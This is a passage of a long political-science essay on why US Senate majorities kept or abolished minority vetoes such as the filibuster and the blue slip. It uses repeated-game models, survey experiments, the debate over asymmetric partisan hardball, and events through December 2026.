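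Senators serving a final term will also not be in office to face later retaliation. The study of retiring senators suggests that this matters less than self-interest alone would predict. Their party still has a reputation to protect after they leave, and some senators may believe in restraint. Turnover could still weaken restraint if new senators inherit their party's grievances without having taken part in the bargains that settled earlier disputes.

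Finally, a game with only two players leaves out voters, who might punish whichever party abandons restraint. Survey experiments suggest that voters seldom punish this much. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) cites an experiment in which hypothetical candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percentage points of the vote overall, but only about 3.5 points in the scenarios most like real elections.

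Topaz adds the possibility that the public also dislikes people who confront norm-breakers. The model has three kinds of actors: disruptors who break democratic norms, defenders who confront them, and a public that spares the disruptors and penalizes the defenders. Defenders win any direct contest with disruptors. But confrontation also harms the defenders, so when disruptors are rare, people who avoid confrontation begin to replace them. Disruptors then spread again because those people will not punish them. Under other assumptions, the public and the disruptors coexist permanently, and the defenders may disappear.

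The model depends on the assumption that people who excuse norm-breaking are largely the same people who resent confrontation. Topaz says nobody has tested this directly. If it is true, a party that answers a breach with open retaliation may lose as much support as the party that committed the breach. The model also leaves out a difficulty in the Senate, where both parties claimed to be the defenders.

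## How polarization weakens restraint, and whether both parties escalated equally

The threat of retaliation restrains the parties only while the temptation to abandon restraint is not too strong. Polarization is the most common explanation for why that temptation grew. The word covers two changes. The parties can move apart in policy, so that when one wins, its laws and judges are further from what the other wants. Their politicians and supporters can also become more hostile to each other, even if their policies do not change.

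According to the policy argument, as the parties move apart, each loses more when the other wins, so a senator who holds back gives up more. Fewer senators hold views between the two parties, so fewer are willing to broker deals. Voters with strong policy preferences forgive their own party for breaking norms, because punishing it would put the other party in power, and a senator who shows restraint gets little credit from them.

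### The widening gap in policy

Political scientists measure the gap between the parties in Congress from recorded votes. They place legislators who usually vote together close to one another on a line from left to right, then compare the typical Democrat with the typical Republican. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* cites a review by Michael Barber and Nolan McCarty, who found that the gap was small from the 1930s to the mid-1970s, when Congress had many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. The gap has since widened steadily in both chambers. McCarty attributes most of the divergence to Republicans moving right.

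These scores show how legislators vote, which is not always what they believe. Party leaders choose which bills reach the floor, and a leader who schedules votes to embarrass the other party can widen the measured gap without anyone changing their mind. Surveys of the public don't have this problem, and they also show the parties separating. *Constitutional Hardball Yes, Asymmetric Not So Much* (Bernstein 2018) cites Pew Research Center figures on people with consistently liberal or conservative views. The share of Republicans who were consistently conservative fell from 13 percent in 1994 to 6 percent in 2004, then rose to 20 percent in 2014. The share of Democrats who were consistently liberal rose from 5 percent to 13 percent and then 23 percent over the same years.

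A wider gap between the parties may not weaken restraint. Each party loses more by letting the other's judges through, but a majority that expects to need the veto later also has more reason to keep it. If polarization simply doubled every payoff in the repeated game between the parties, they would need no more patience than before to sustain restraint. They need more only if mutual restraint loses value relative to the other outcomes, perhaps because each party dislikes the judges it lets through more than it used to. With payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, lowering the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 3 raises the minimum discount factor from 0.25 to 0.5.

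### Fewer senators in the middle

In the mid-twentieth century, legislators who considered hardball could expect opposition from members of their own party, which made it riskier and less likely to work. Fishkin and Pozen argue that this obstacle has largely disappeared. They quote one scholar as saying that moderate Republicans in Congress have faced "virtual extinction," while the number of moderate Democrats has also fallen. They also cite a study by Sean Theriault and David Rohde, who traced nearly all of the growing gap between the parties in Senate voting to Republicans who had entered the House after 1978 and later moved to the Senate.

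The votes on the nuclear option fit this account. Seven Republicans refused to support it in 2005, three Democrats voted against it in 2013, and no Republican voted against it in 2017, when three could have stopped it.

But the disappearance of moderates cannot be the whole explanation. John McCain, Lindsey Graham and Susan Collins, three of the seven Republicans who helped broker the 2005 deal that saved the filibuster for judicial nominees, were still in the Senate in 2017. All three voted to abolish it for Supreme Court nominees, although their votes would have been enough to save it. They may have changed their views, decided that the 2013 vote had released them from any obligation, or found it more dangerous to defy their party.

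### How far voters forgive their own party

The best evidence on voters comes from the experiment that produced the figures Topaz cites on how little voters punish undemocratic candidates. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) surveyed 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018 and asked each of them to make 16 choices between two made-up candidates for a state legislature, with parties, policies and personal details assigned at random. In some pairs, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as wanting fewer polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party. In an earlier round of the survey, the vast majority of respondents had correctly identified such practices as undemocratic.

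The penalty for taking an undemocratic position shrank from about 12 points to 3.5 in pairs that resembled real elections, where the candidates belonged to different parties and held policies that matched their party. When respondents chose between a Democrat and a Republican, 63.1 percent supported their own party's candidate if neither candidate had taken an undemocratic position, and 54.8 percent did if only their own party's candidate had taken one. So only about 13 percent of those supporters were willing to switch parties over it.

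Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters care about both policy and democracy. In the simplest version, policy lies on a line, with candidate 1 to the right of candidate 2. A voter at position x gets this payoff from candidate j:

u = −a(x − xⱼ)² − dMⱼ

Here xⱼ is the candidate's position, a is how much the voter cares about policy, and d is how much the voter cares about democracy. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. If only candidate 1 has taken one, voters on that candidate's side of the midpoint will vote for the opponent if they are within d/[2a(x₁ − x₂)] of the midpoint. Voters further out will stay with candidate 1 because the policy difference matters more to them than the undemocratic position.

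Suppose a is 8, d is 2, and the candidates stand at 0.2 and −0.2. Voters up to about 0.31 from the midpoint will desert the undemocratic candidate. If the candidates move out to 0.4 and −0.4, that distance falls by half, to about 0.16, even though voters care about democracy as much as before.

In the experiment, 15.9 percent of respondents deserted the undemocratic candidate when the candidates' policies were the same or their differences canceled out, and the rate fell substantially as the platforms moved apart. Graham and Svolik also calculated that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate made up only of people who saw little policy difference between the candidates, but only 3.0 points among people with the strongest preferences.

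A real election gave similar results. The night before Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail and could not react to the news. Graham and Svolik compared how absentee and election-day votes had shifted since 2016 and found that voters punished Gianforte by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts. He won the election, 50.2 percent to 44.1 percent.

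Applying these results to the filibuster takes some extrapolation, because none of the undemocratic positions concerned Senate procedure and many people would not regard abolishing the filibuster as undemocratic. The closest position that Graham and Svolik tested was probably that a governor should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate. Candidates who took that position lost 10.5 points, one of the smallest penalties, while those who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1. If voters object this mildly to a governor bypassing a legislature, they are unlikely to punish a senator over cloture.

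Direct survey questions about norms give more hopeful results. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that Americans in both parties overwhelmingly endorse democratic norms and reject political violence. The findings are compatible, since a person can sincerely disapprove of a tactic and still vote for the candidate who used it. That vote matters more than the disapproval to a senator deciding whether to break a norm.

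### Whether voters punish compromise

Restraint over a veto usually involves compromise, so it also depends on how voters treat politicians who make deals. *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball*, presented in April 2026, reports evidence that voters penalize politicians for compromising, and argues that opponents of antidemocratic acts may therefore do better with hardball of their own. If voters do behave this way, a senator who joins an agreement like the one in 2005 loses support at home for protecting a veto that benefits both parties.

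Compromise may be riskier for Republican politicians than for Democratic ones. Fishkin and Pozen cite a 2010 poll in which a clear majority of Republicans preferred politicians who "stand firm" and a large majority of Democrats preferred those who compromise. Poll answers don't always match how people vote, but primary elections in those years fit the same pattern. From 2010 to 2014, more than a dozen challengers from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that regarded ordinary bargaining in Washington as corrupt, defeated Republican members of Congress in primaries. One of them beat Eric Cantor, the House majority leader. Very few Democratic members lost primaries to challengers from the left.

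### Hostility between the parties

When the parties are far apart on policy, voters give up more by voting for the other side. Hostility may work differently, by making people see less wrong in breaking a norm. In one experiment that Topaz describes, researchers varied which party held power in a made-up scenario and found that people were more willing to accept norm-eroding policies when their own party was in power. This gap more than doubled when the researchers first asked respondents to list ways the other party threatened them. The prompt did not change anyone's policies, so the result suggests that feeling threatened can by itself weaken support for norms.

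*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that participants who began the experiment more hostile to the other party expressed more support for antidemocratic practices, and the relationship was statistically strong. Polarization on the issues had no detectable relationship with that support once the analysis accounted for hostility. These results are correlational, so they do not prove that hostility causes people to accept such practices. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* found that even people who strongly disliked the other party mostly rejected norm violations.

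Both kinds of polarization could therefore contribute. A Republican who opposes a Democrat's judges because they would decide cases differently could accept a more moderate nominee. A Republican who thinks the Democrats are too dangerous to be allowed a victory might not accept anyone. Senate Republicans behaved more like the second when they refused to let President Obama fill three seats on the D.C. Circuit with any nominee, although they could also have been protecting the court's existing balance for policy reasons.

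### Competition, courts and organized groups

Besides polarizing, the parties began to trade control of the Senate more often, and the political scientist Frances Lee argues that this competition itself makes them more confrontational. A minority that could win the next election has a reason to deny the majority any success, even on matters where the two could agree. *A systems framework for remedying dysfunction in U.S. democracy* (Wang, Cervas and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that when the parties are almost equally strong, a small gain in support can bring a large gain in power, which makes bending the rules more worthwhile. But competition explains heavy use of the veto better than it explains its abolition, because a majority close to losing power has more reason to keep the veto.

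Federal judges serve for life, so a party that fills the courts keeps some of its influence long after it loses an election. Wang and colleagues argue that any rule that turns a temporary majority into a lasting advantage encourages hardball. They add that lower confirmation thresholds both result from polarization and increase it. But life tenure is as old as the Constitution, so it cannot explain a change that began in recent decades unless the courts also began to decide more of the issues the parties care about. Wang and colleagues offer a framework for future models and do not test these claims with new data.

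Advocacy organizations and donors may be another cause, since they can reward senators who fight and fund challengers against those who do not. Fishkin and Pozen note that Senate Democrats filibustered Neil Gorsuch in 2017 under heavy pressure from progressive groups. Such pressure may also be how polarization affects senators and, if so, the two explanations are compatible.

| Explanation | Where restraint should fail most | What fits it poorly |
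|---|---|---|
| Distance in policy | Where the parties' positions have moved furthest apart | Senators forced cloture votes on nominees whom nobody opposed |
| Hostility | Everywhere, including where the parties agree | The filibuster against legislation survived |
| Near-even competition | When either party could win the next election | Majorities gave up vetoes they were likely to need soon |
| Power of the courts | On judges, above all for the highest courts | Republicans also filibustered executive nominees |
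| Organized groups | Among senators who depend on the groups or fear a primary | Groups sometimes press for restraint |

National trends can't easily separate these explanations, because polarization and competition have both grown since about 1980. State legislatures would be a better test. In some states the parties are far apart but one always wins, while in others more moderate parties compete in close elections. Hardball should be more common in the second group if competition drives it. States also differ in how long judges serve, so researchers could check whether fights over judges are milder where terms are short. Within the Senate, they could compare members of the same party with similar voting records who do and don't face a serious primary challenge.

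### The claim that Republicans escalated more

Fishkin and Pozen argue that polarization did not affect both parties equally. They claim that from the mid-1990s Republican officials played constitutional hardball more often and more aggressively than Democrats, especially in Congress. Their claim is weaker for judges because, in their view, obstruction of appeals-court nominees was among the areas where the parties were most alike. Their general claim could therefore be right even if the escalation from 2003 to 2013 was roughly even.

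Their case rests on a long list of episodes. Republicans shut down the government in 1995 and 1996 to gain leverage over President Clinton and impeached him in 1998. Dan Burton, a Republican committee chairman, issued 1,052 subpoenas to the Clinton administration and other Democratic targets between 1997 and 2002. Senate Republicans fired the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, after he ruled against their plan to pass tax cuts through budget reconciliation. During Obama's presidency, Republicans in Congress repeatedly threatened to let the government default on its debt.

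The list of Democratic examples is shorter. It includes the filibusters of President Bush's judges, the brief "pro forma" sessions that kept Bush from making appointments while the Senate was away, and Obama's programs deferring deportation for large groups of immigrants. Fishkin and Pozen point out that Republicans later copied several Democratic tactics, including pro forma sessions and changing the filibuster rules by simple majority. They add that, as of 2018, Democrats had not copied some of the harshest Republican tactics, such as credibly threatening a default or impeaching a president.

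Fishkin and Pozen propose several reasons why Republicans escalated more than Democrats. Republican incumbents had more to fear from primary challengers, and conservative donors and media were readier to reward confrontation. About 47 percent of consistent conservatives named Fox News as their main source of political news, while consistent liberals relied on a wider range of outlets, many of which valued neutrality. A party that distrusts government also has less to lose when government stops working, so it can threaten a shutdown more credibly.

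They also point to a difference in how the parties see the Constitution. Many conservatives believe that courts and politicians abandoned its original meaning during the twentieth century and that their task is to restore it. If that is right, the unwritten norms that developed in the meantime deserve little respect. Democrats mostly defend the constitutional law of that period, so they have more reason to keep its customs.

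These causes make the claim more plausible, but they are not evidence that Republicans played more hardball. Fishkin and Pozen base that conclusion on their reading of the episodes. They doubt that anyone could measure hardball on a numerical scale, and they acknowledge that their own politics may make Republican examples easier for them to notice.

### Bernstein's reply and the answer to it

Bernstein agrees that Republicans have played more hardball than they used to but doubts that they have outdone Democrats. He begins with government shutdowns, arguing that when the president vetoes a spending bill Congress has passed, one could blame the president for the shutdown as easily as Congress. If Congress is to blame whenever it refuses the president's terms, he argues, Democrats did so first. The government shut down for four days in 1981 after the Democratic House rejected President Reagan's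 demands, and eight more times under Reagan and the first President Bush.

Bernstein also asks how anyone could weigh one act against another. Republicans denied Merrick Garland a vote on his nomination to the Supreme Court, and Democrats denied Miguel Estrada a vote on his nomination to an appeals court. Garland's case may count for more because the Supreme Court matters more, or Estrada's may because it came first and weakened the norm that might have protected Garland. Bernstein suspects that the apparent consensus that Republicans escalated more exists mostly among liberals, because the commentators whom Fishkin and Pozen quote lean left.

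He adds Democratic examples, mostly from the executive branch under Obama. The administration refused to defend a federal law against same-sex marriage in the Supreme Court, went ahead with military action in Libya although its own lawyers thought a law limiting such action applied, and reached a nuclear agreement with Iran despite strong opposition in Congress. Fishkin and Pozen had described Democrats as more apologetic about hardball, but Bernstein finds no apology in Obama's 2014 remark to his cabinet, "I've got a pen and I've got a phone."

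His most useful point is that Republicans in Congress had more opportunity to play hardball. During the period in question, they controlled at least one chamber under a Democratic president for twelve years, while Democrats did so under a Republican president for only three and a half. Congressional leaders have much more reason to play hardball against a president from the other party, so Republicans in Congress could have committed more than three times as many acts of hardball as Democrats without being any more inclined to it.

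But opportunity cannot explain everything on the list. A Senate minority can filibuster no matter which party controls the chambers, and Democrats blocked ten of Bush's nominees while Republicans held both. Opportunity also does not explain why Republicans threatened default under Obama, while Democrats who controlled Congress in 2007 and 2008 did not under Bush.

Fishkin and Pozen answered in 2019 that Bernstein had confused reciprocity with symmetry. Both sides can play hardball, often in response to each other, even when one plays it more. They had also limited their claim to the years since the mid-1990s and suggested that the imbalance might reverse over longer cycles, so the shutdowns of the 1980s did not contradict their claim.

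Fishkin and Pozen thought it was possible to assign blame for a shutdown, and used the one under way when they wrote as an example. President Trump had said on television that he would be "proud to shut down the government for border security." Democrats kept passing bills to reopen it on existing terms, while Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a border wall. Only Trump was using the shutdown to win something new. Fishkin and Pozen considered this strong evidence that he was playing more aggressive hardball, but not proof, because a recent emergency might justify demanding a change.

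They also offered a comparison from the states. In December 2018, Republican legislators in Wisconsin and Michigan passed bills to take powers away from newly elected Democratic governors, and national Republican leaders said little. Michigan's outgoing Republican governor vetoed some of the most contentious bills. That same month, New Jersey Democrats proposed a change to redistricting that many observers saw as a way to entrench their majority, but dropped it after liberal groups and leading Democrats objected. This suggests that a party's allies can restrain it as well as push it, and that Democrats had more allies who restrained them. But it is a single comparison, and the reply mostly does not answer Bernstein's argument about opportunity.

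### Evidence since 2019

Later research suggests that any asymmetry lies more in the parties' leaders than in their voters. *It's Not Just Trump* finds that supporters of both parties accept norm violations more readily when the president is from their own party. Graham and Svolik found about the same double standard in each party. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, the one clear exception was Republicans' strong support for putting loyalty to party above the Constitution in contested elections.

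The evidence about leaders shows a larger difference between the parties. *It's Not Just Trump* cites expert assessments that by 2019 the Republican Party resembled the governing parties of Hungary, Turkey and India more than mainstream European conservatives. It also cites a study of all 50 states from 2000 to 2018, which found that Republican control of a state's government sharply reduced its score on measures of democracy. Bernstein's worry about the politics of those making the judgments applies to the expert assessments. Neither measure counts acts of hardball. If Republican voters are not unusually tolerant of norm-breaking, any asymmetry is more likely to come from primaries, donors and media than from the general electorate.

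Fishkin and Pozen predicted that the asymmetry would outlast Trump's presidency. Since then, Democrats have taken up several tactics that had looked mainly Republican. House Democrats impeached Trump in 2019 and again in 2021. In 2025, Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts mid-decade to gain seats, and California Democrats then won voters' approval for a new map of their own.

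The most striking change is in shutdowns. In January 2018 Senate Democrats forced a shutdown over immigration and gave in within three days. In October 2025 they used the filibuster to block a bill that would have kept the government open on existing terms, because they wanted to extend health insurance subsidies that were about to expire. That shutdown lasted 43 days. By the test Fishkin and Pozen applied to Trump, Democrats were now the ones demanding something new, though they could argue that the subsidies' approaching expiry was the kind of emergency that justified it.

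Republicans also escalated. In January 2021, 147 Republican members of Congress voted to reject some of Joe Biden's electoral votes. House Republicans used the threat of default to win spending cuts in 2023, a tactic Democrats have not matched. Senate Republicans used the nuclear option again in 2025, though they kept the legislative filibuster.

The gap between the parties' willingness to play hardball has probably narrowed, at least for shutdowns and redistricting. This is consistent with Fishkin and Pozen's prediction that Democrats would play harder while Trump was in office and fall behind again afterward. Trump's return to the presidency in 2025 has postponed the test of whether they will fall behind again.

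## Why the filibuster against legislation outlasted the one against nominees

In April 2017, Republican senators abolished the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees but kept it for legislation. Their party also held the House and the presidency, so without the legislative filibuster it could have passed laws with no Democratic votes. Democrats also kept it when they controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2021 and 2022, as did Republicans in 2025 and 2026. Polarization alone can't explain why the legislative filibuster survived, since equally polarized senators abolished the one against nominees.

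In 2013, Senate Democrats had less reason to end the filibuster against legislation than the one against nominees. Republicans controlled the House and would have stopped most of what Democrats could have passed with 51 votes, whereas the House has no say over nominees. But the parties of the three later Senate majorities also controlled the House, so their restraint needs a different explanation.

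### The letter of 61 senators

In the same month that the Senate voted on Gorsuch, 61 senators from both parties wrote to Mitch McConnell, asking him to preserve the filibuster for legislation. Susan Collins helped lead the effort. Roll Call quotes the signers as "united in our determination" to protect extended debate on bills. If all the signers meant it, at most 39 senators might have voted to abolish the legislative filibuster.

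Many of the senators who signed the 2017 letter later changed their minds. In January 2022 every Senate Democrat except Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema voted for an exception to the filibuster that would have helped pass a voting rights bill. Sinema was not in the Senate in 2017, so every Democratic signer still serving, except possibly Manchin, voted for the exception. More than a dozen Republican signers were still in the Senate in August 2026, and they were divided. John Thune, by then the majority leader, was still refusing to end the filibuster, while Mike Lee of Utah was leading the campaign to abolish it.

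Democrats had nothing to lose by signing in 2017, because they were in the minority and the filibuster protected them. The Republican signatures are better evidence of restraint, since those senators were giving up a power their party could have used at once.

### Group confirmations in September 2025

Senate majorities meanwhile kept reducing the minority's power over nominees. In 2019 the majority set a precedent that cut debate after cloture to two hours for trial judges and most executive officials. The minority could still delay confirmations, because the Senate had to consider nominees one at a time unless all 100 senators agreed to group them. Before 2013 the Senate confirmed the vast majority of nominees without a recorded vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the share confirmed that way fell to 37 percent in 2023 and 2024, when Republicans were in the minority,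 and to zero in the first nine months of 2025, when Democrats were.

On September 11, 2025, after talks with Democrats about a smaller change failed, Republicans used the nuclear option, voting 53 to 45 to let a simple majority end debate on a resolution that groups nominees together. Six days later they voted 52 to 47 to apply the same threshold to the grouped nominees themselves, and the next day the Senate confirmed the first 48. A group can include hundreds of people, but not nominees for lifetime federal judgeships or for 21 senior posts, such as secretary of state.

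Republicans used the nuclear option in 2025 for assistant secretaries and ambassadors, so they did not object to the method itself. They held back from using it on legislation for a reason particular to legislation.

### Trump's campaign for the SAVE America Act

In 2026 President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to end the filibuster so that they could pass the SAVE America Act, which would require people to prove their citizenship to register to vote and to show identification at the polls. He had argued since the government shutdown of autumn 2025 that Democrats would abolish the filibuster as soon as they could, so Republicans might as well do it first. This argument for pre-emption assumes that the other side is certain to abolish the veto, which the Democrats' vote in 2022 made plausible.

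Thune usually answered by pointing to the vote count. When the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said in July that Trump's patience was running out, Thune replied that "she or somebody else ought to get on the phone and get the votes" (Alic and Lim, *Thune retorts after White House says Trump patience is dwindling*, 2026). *Thune Says Votes Aren't There for Filibuster Change* (Hannity Staff, 2026) reports that he told the broadcaster Sean Hannity that "the votes are not there to do it." In August, Republicans ended an overnight standoff without passing the SAVE America Act and put off the fight until September (Associated Press, *Trump push fails to deliver Senate vote on SAVE America Act*, 2026).

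Thune did not act because too many of his colleagues were opposed. John Curtis of Utah explained his opposition in a newspaper article. He promised that "under no circumstance" would he support ending or altering the filibuster, and warned that a party that did so would see its agenda undone by the next majority. Curtis was saying that Democrats could later use 51 votes to repeal whatever Republicans had passed with 51.

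Kevin Cramer of North Dakota thought many more Republicans agreed with Curtis than would say so. He complained that "the other 25 or 30 people" who opposed abolition kept quiet, leaving the impression that only four or five senators stood in Trump's way. Cramer was guessing at his colleagues' private views, but he talks to them regularly and had little to gain by inventing the number. If he was right, abolition was much further from passing than public statements suggested.

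Several senators switched sides:

- Lee went from signing the 2017 letter to leading the campaign for abolition.
- John Cornyn of Texas came out for abolition in March 2026, while he was running for another term, and said that the elections bill mattered more than the filibuster. Trump endorsed his opponent, Ken Paxton, and Cornyn lost the primary. At the end of July he shared Curtis's article online without comment.
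- John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had campaigned against the filibuster in 2022. He called that position "horribly wrong" in July 2026, after seeing what Trump and a Republican Congress might do without it.

Each of these changes suited the senator's situation at the time. Lee and Cornyn turned against the filibuster when their party had the majority, and Fetterman came to value it when his was in the minority. They may all have been sincere, since it is easier to see the case for a minority veto after losing an election. Fetterman's new position will be harder for him to hold from January 2027, when his party takes the majority.

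### After the midterms

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November 2026 and will hold 56 in the new Congress, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. They could abolish the filibuster even if five of their senators refused. In 2022, when they held 50 seats, two refusals were enough to defeat them.

On December 1 Chuck Schumer defeated Chris Van Hollen in a secret ballot for Democratic leader. Mesa reports that Van Hollen wanted to end the filibuster, while Schumer had refused since the election to take a position. Twelve people voted for Van Hollen, according to Chantelle Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026). Schumer avoided the question again at a press conference that day (Stella, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, 2026).

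The ballot is weak evidence of how many Democrats would vote for abolition. Van Hollen had campaigned mainly as a new and more aggressive leader, and News From The States' *Running for US Senate leader, Van Hollen backs ending filibuster* (2026) reports that he said the final decision would not be his. He also wanted Democrats to try to win over four Republicans before changing any rules. Other Democrats disagree about the rule. Andy Kim of New Jersey called a change "a double-edged sword" and wanted to try other routes first, while Ed Markey of Massachusetts was more open to one. Several of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states. The political scientist Gregory Wawro told Greene not to expect every Democrat to vote the same way.

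Democrats also have little to gain from abolition before 2029. Trump can veto their bills until he leaves office that January, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*, published by Independent Voter News on December 4, 2026, described five approaches Democrats were considering and noted that Trump's veto could make even the most sweeping ineffective until 2029. Trump's prediction will therefore still be untested if Democrats keep the filibuster in 2027. A fairer test would come if they won the presidency in 2028 and kept both chambers.

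### The blue slip as a second test

The blue slip has even less formal basis than the filibuster. The chair of the Judiciary Committee sends the form to both home-state senators, but no Senate rule requires this, and the committee's own rules don't mention it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Blue Slip Process for U.S. Circuit and District Court Nominations (1917-Present)* (2025) explains that each chair decides how much an objection counts. A chair could therefore end the practice without the nuclear option or any other vote.

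The blue slip dates from at least 1917, when Thomas Hardwick of Georgia used it to object to a nominee as "personally offensive and objectionable to me." The committee still sent the nomination to the floor, with a negative recommendation, and the Senate rejected it. The blue slip became a veto only in 1956, when James Eastland of Mississippi became chair and refused to proceed without approval from both home-state senators. He kept this policy for 22 years.

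Edward Kennedy relaxed the policy on senators' objections to judicial nominees in 1979 because he wanted more women and members of racial minorities on the courts. Presidents had appointed only 12 women and 34 members of racial minorities to these courts before then, and they appointed 23 and 39 during Kennedy's two years as chair. The new policy can't have caused much of that increase directly, because Kennedy held a hearing over a senator's objection only once, and that nominee went no further. But it may have discouraged senators from objecting.

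Later chairs changed the blue-slip policy several times, and not always for partisan reasons. Orrin Hatch, a Republican, let home-state senators block President Clinton's nominees but was less strict in 2003 and 2004, when the president was a Republican. Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, required both blue slips even when this hurt his own party. Between 2009 and 2014 he let home-state senators block 11 of President Obama's nominees, although he could have ignored their objections.

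Charles Grassley, a Republican, followed the same policy when he became chair in 2015, but in 2017 he announced that one senator could no longer block an appeals-court nominee. He said these courts cover several states, so there was less reason to defer to the senators from any one state. McConnell had pressed for the change. He wanted the blue slip to be a sign of how a senator would vote "rather than a blackball," Law360 reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *History of the Blue Slip* defended Grassley by noting that the Democrats who had stopped 41 senators from blocking a nominee now wanted to let one senator do it.

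The committee also said in its paper that chairs had allowed hearings despite an objection in 25 of the previous 36 years. That count appears to treat only Leahy's years as strict. The Congressional Research Service finds that Hatch under Clinton and Arlen Specter in 2005 and 2006 also refused to proceed without both forms, which would cut the total to about 17. In practice the veto had been stronger than even these figures suggest. The Service found that only four of the more than 2,500 judges the Senate confirmed from 1956 to 2016 lacked the support of both home-state senators.

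The Senate confirmed the first appeals-court judge under the new policy in January 2018 and had confirmed 27 over such objections by November 2025, including five of President Biden's nominees. Richard Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, kept the Republican policy, just as Republicans had kept the lower cloture threshold they condemned in 2013.

Home-state senators could still use the blue slip to veto nominees to the district courts, the federal trial courts, in December 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Presses Republicans to End Blue Slip Check on Nominees* (2025) reports that Trump demanded in July 2025 that Grassley end it "IMMEDIATELY" because Democratic senators were using it to block his choices for U.S. attorney, the chief federal prosecutor in a district. Grassley refused. Washington Examiner's *GOP stands firm in 'blue slip' battle with Trump despite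 prosecutor setbacks* reports that his office said nominees without blue slips "don't have the votes" in committee or on the Senate floor. Republicans held the committee only 12 to 10, so a single defector could stop a nominee, and Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Thom Tillis of North Carolina had promised to vote against any judicial nominee whom a home-state senator opposed.

By June 2026 Grassley was less patient. In *Grassley Drills Into Democrats for Bad-Faith Obstruction of Blue Slips* (Grassley, 2026), he called the practice "more untenable" and accused Schumer of refusing for more than a year even to discuss vacancies in New York. Trump had just said he would not proceed with a new director of national intelligence until he got a new U.S. attorney in Manhattan. Grassley said that senators from the opposing party had returned hundreds of blue slips under Biden and in Trump's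 first term but very few since. This is the usual complaint of a majority whose opponents overuse a veto, but he asked Democrats to change their conduct and left the veto in place. A few cooperated, including Fetterman and both senators from Michigan, who returned blue slips for two of Trump's judges.

After the midterms, the blue slip blocked a Republican president's nominee in a Republican state. Cornyn, who was about to leave the Senate, withheld his blue slip from Elliot Gaiser, a Justice Department official and Trump's nominee to a trial court in Dallas. "The Senate's not supposed to be a rubber stamp," he said (Parry, *Fury as Republican Senator Blocks Trump's Conservative Judge Nomination*, 2026). Ted Cruz, the other Texas senator, warned that Democrats would keep the seat empty once they took over. Trump asked the Senate to override Cornyn, but on November 30 he gave up and nominated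 Stephen Fahey, whom Cornyn had recommended (Associated Press, *Trump withdraws judge nomination after outgoing Texas Sen. John Cornyn objected*, 2026).

Cornyn had already lost his seat, so he had less to fear from Trump than colleagues who still faced primaries. But the rest of the majority could have overridden him and did not.

### Which gains last

Several other vetoes can be compared with the filibuster against legislation.

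| Veto | Who can use it | How long the majority's gain from removing it lasts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filibuster of judges | 41 senators | The judge's career | Gone since 2013 (Supreme Court since 2017) |
| Filibuster of executive nominees | 41 senators | Usually until the president leaves | Gone since 2013 |
| Objection to grouping nominees | One senator | Usually until the president leaves | Gone since 2025 for most executive posts |
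| Blue slip, appeals courts | One home-state senator | The judge's career | No longer a veto since 2017 |
| Blue slip, trial courts | One home-state senator | The judge's career | In force |
| Filibuster of legislation | 41 senators | Until a later Congress repeals the law | In force |

Fear of retaliation could explain why senators treat laws and judges differently. A later majority can repeal a law if it also has the House and the president, but it can't remove judges for their views. A party that abolishes the filibuster for judges therefore keeps much of what it gains, even after its opponents use the same lower threshold, while a party that abolishes it for legislation may lose both its new laws and its old ones. Curtis was worried about this risk, which also helps explain why the 2017 majority ended the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees but kept it for legislation.

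Ending the filibuster for executive nominees brings the majority a shorter-lived gain, because officials usually leave with the president who appointed them. But the majority also risks less, because the lower threshold will only help the other party fill posts faster that it would have filled anyway.

The trial-court blue slip is the hardest case for this explanation, because those judges serve for life and Republicans still kept the veto. They did say they expected to need it. PBS's *Trump and Republican senators fight over blue slip process for judicial nominees* quotes Grassley's claim that Republicans had kept 30 liberals off the bench under Biden, leaving seats for Trump to fill. Tillis called abolition "a terrible, short-sighted ploy" that would let Democrats appoint liberal judges in Republican states. Republicans also had good reason to expect Democrats to keep the veto in turn,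 because Durbin had kept it when he could have dropped it. But Leahy had given them just as good a reason to trust Democrats over the appeals courts, and Grassley ended that veto anyway, so a record of reciprocity was not enough once a seat mattered this much to the party's program.

Fear of quick repeal also can't explain why Republicans kept the filibuster in the weeks after the midterms. They knew they would lose the Senate on January 3, 2027, but until then they could still have abolished the filibuster and passed the elections bill. Democrats could not have repealed the new law before 2029 without Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Republicans may have feared what Democrats would do with 51 votes after 2029, or some may have believed the filibuster was worth keeping.

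### Each senator's own power

Senators may also protect vetoes that give them individual power. This explains the trial-court blue slip better than retaliation does. A trial judge serves in one state, and senators have long expected a large say in the choice. Cornyn got his own candidate nominated for the Dallas seat. If the majority ended the blue slip, its own members would lose some of this influence, whichever party held the White House. Senators have traditionally had less influence over the choice of appeals-court judges, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Republicans gave up less when they changed the blue-slip policy for those seats.

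Even after the 2017 change, senators from the president's party kept some power over appeals-court nominees. On November 10, 2026, the White House withdrew Lee Rudofsky's nomination after both Republican senators from Arkansas objected. They no longer had a formal veto, but Trump needed Republican votes. Home-state Democrats had no comparable leverage, so the change weakened the opposition much more than it weakened the majority's own senators.

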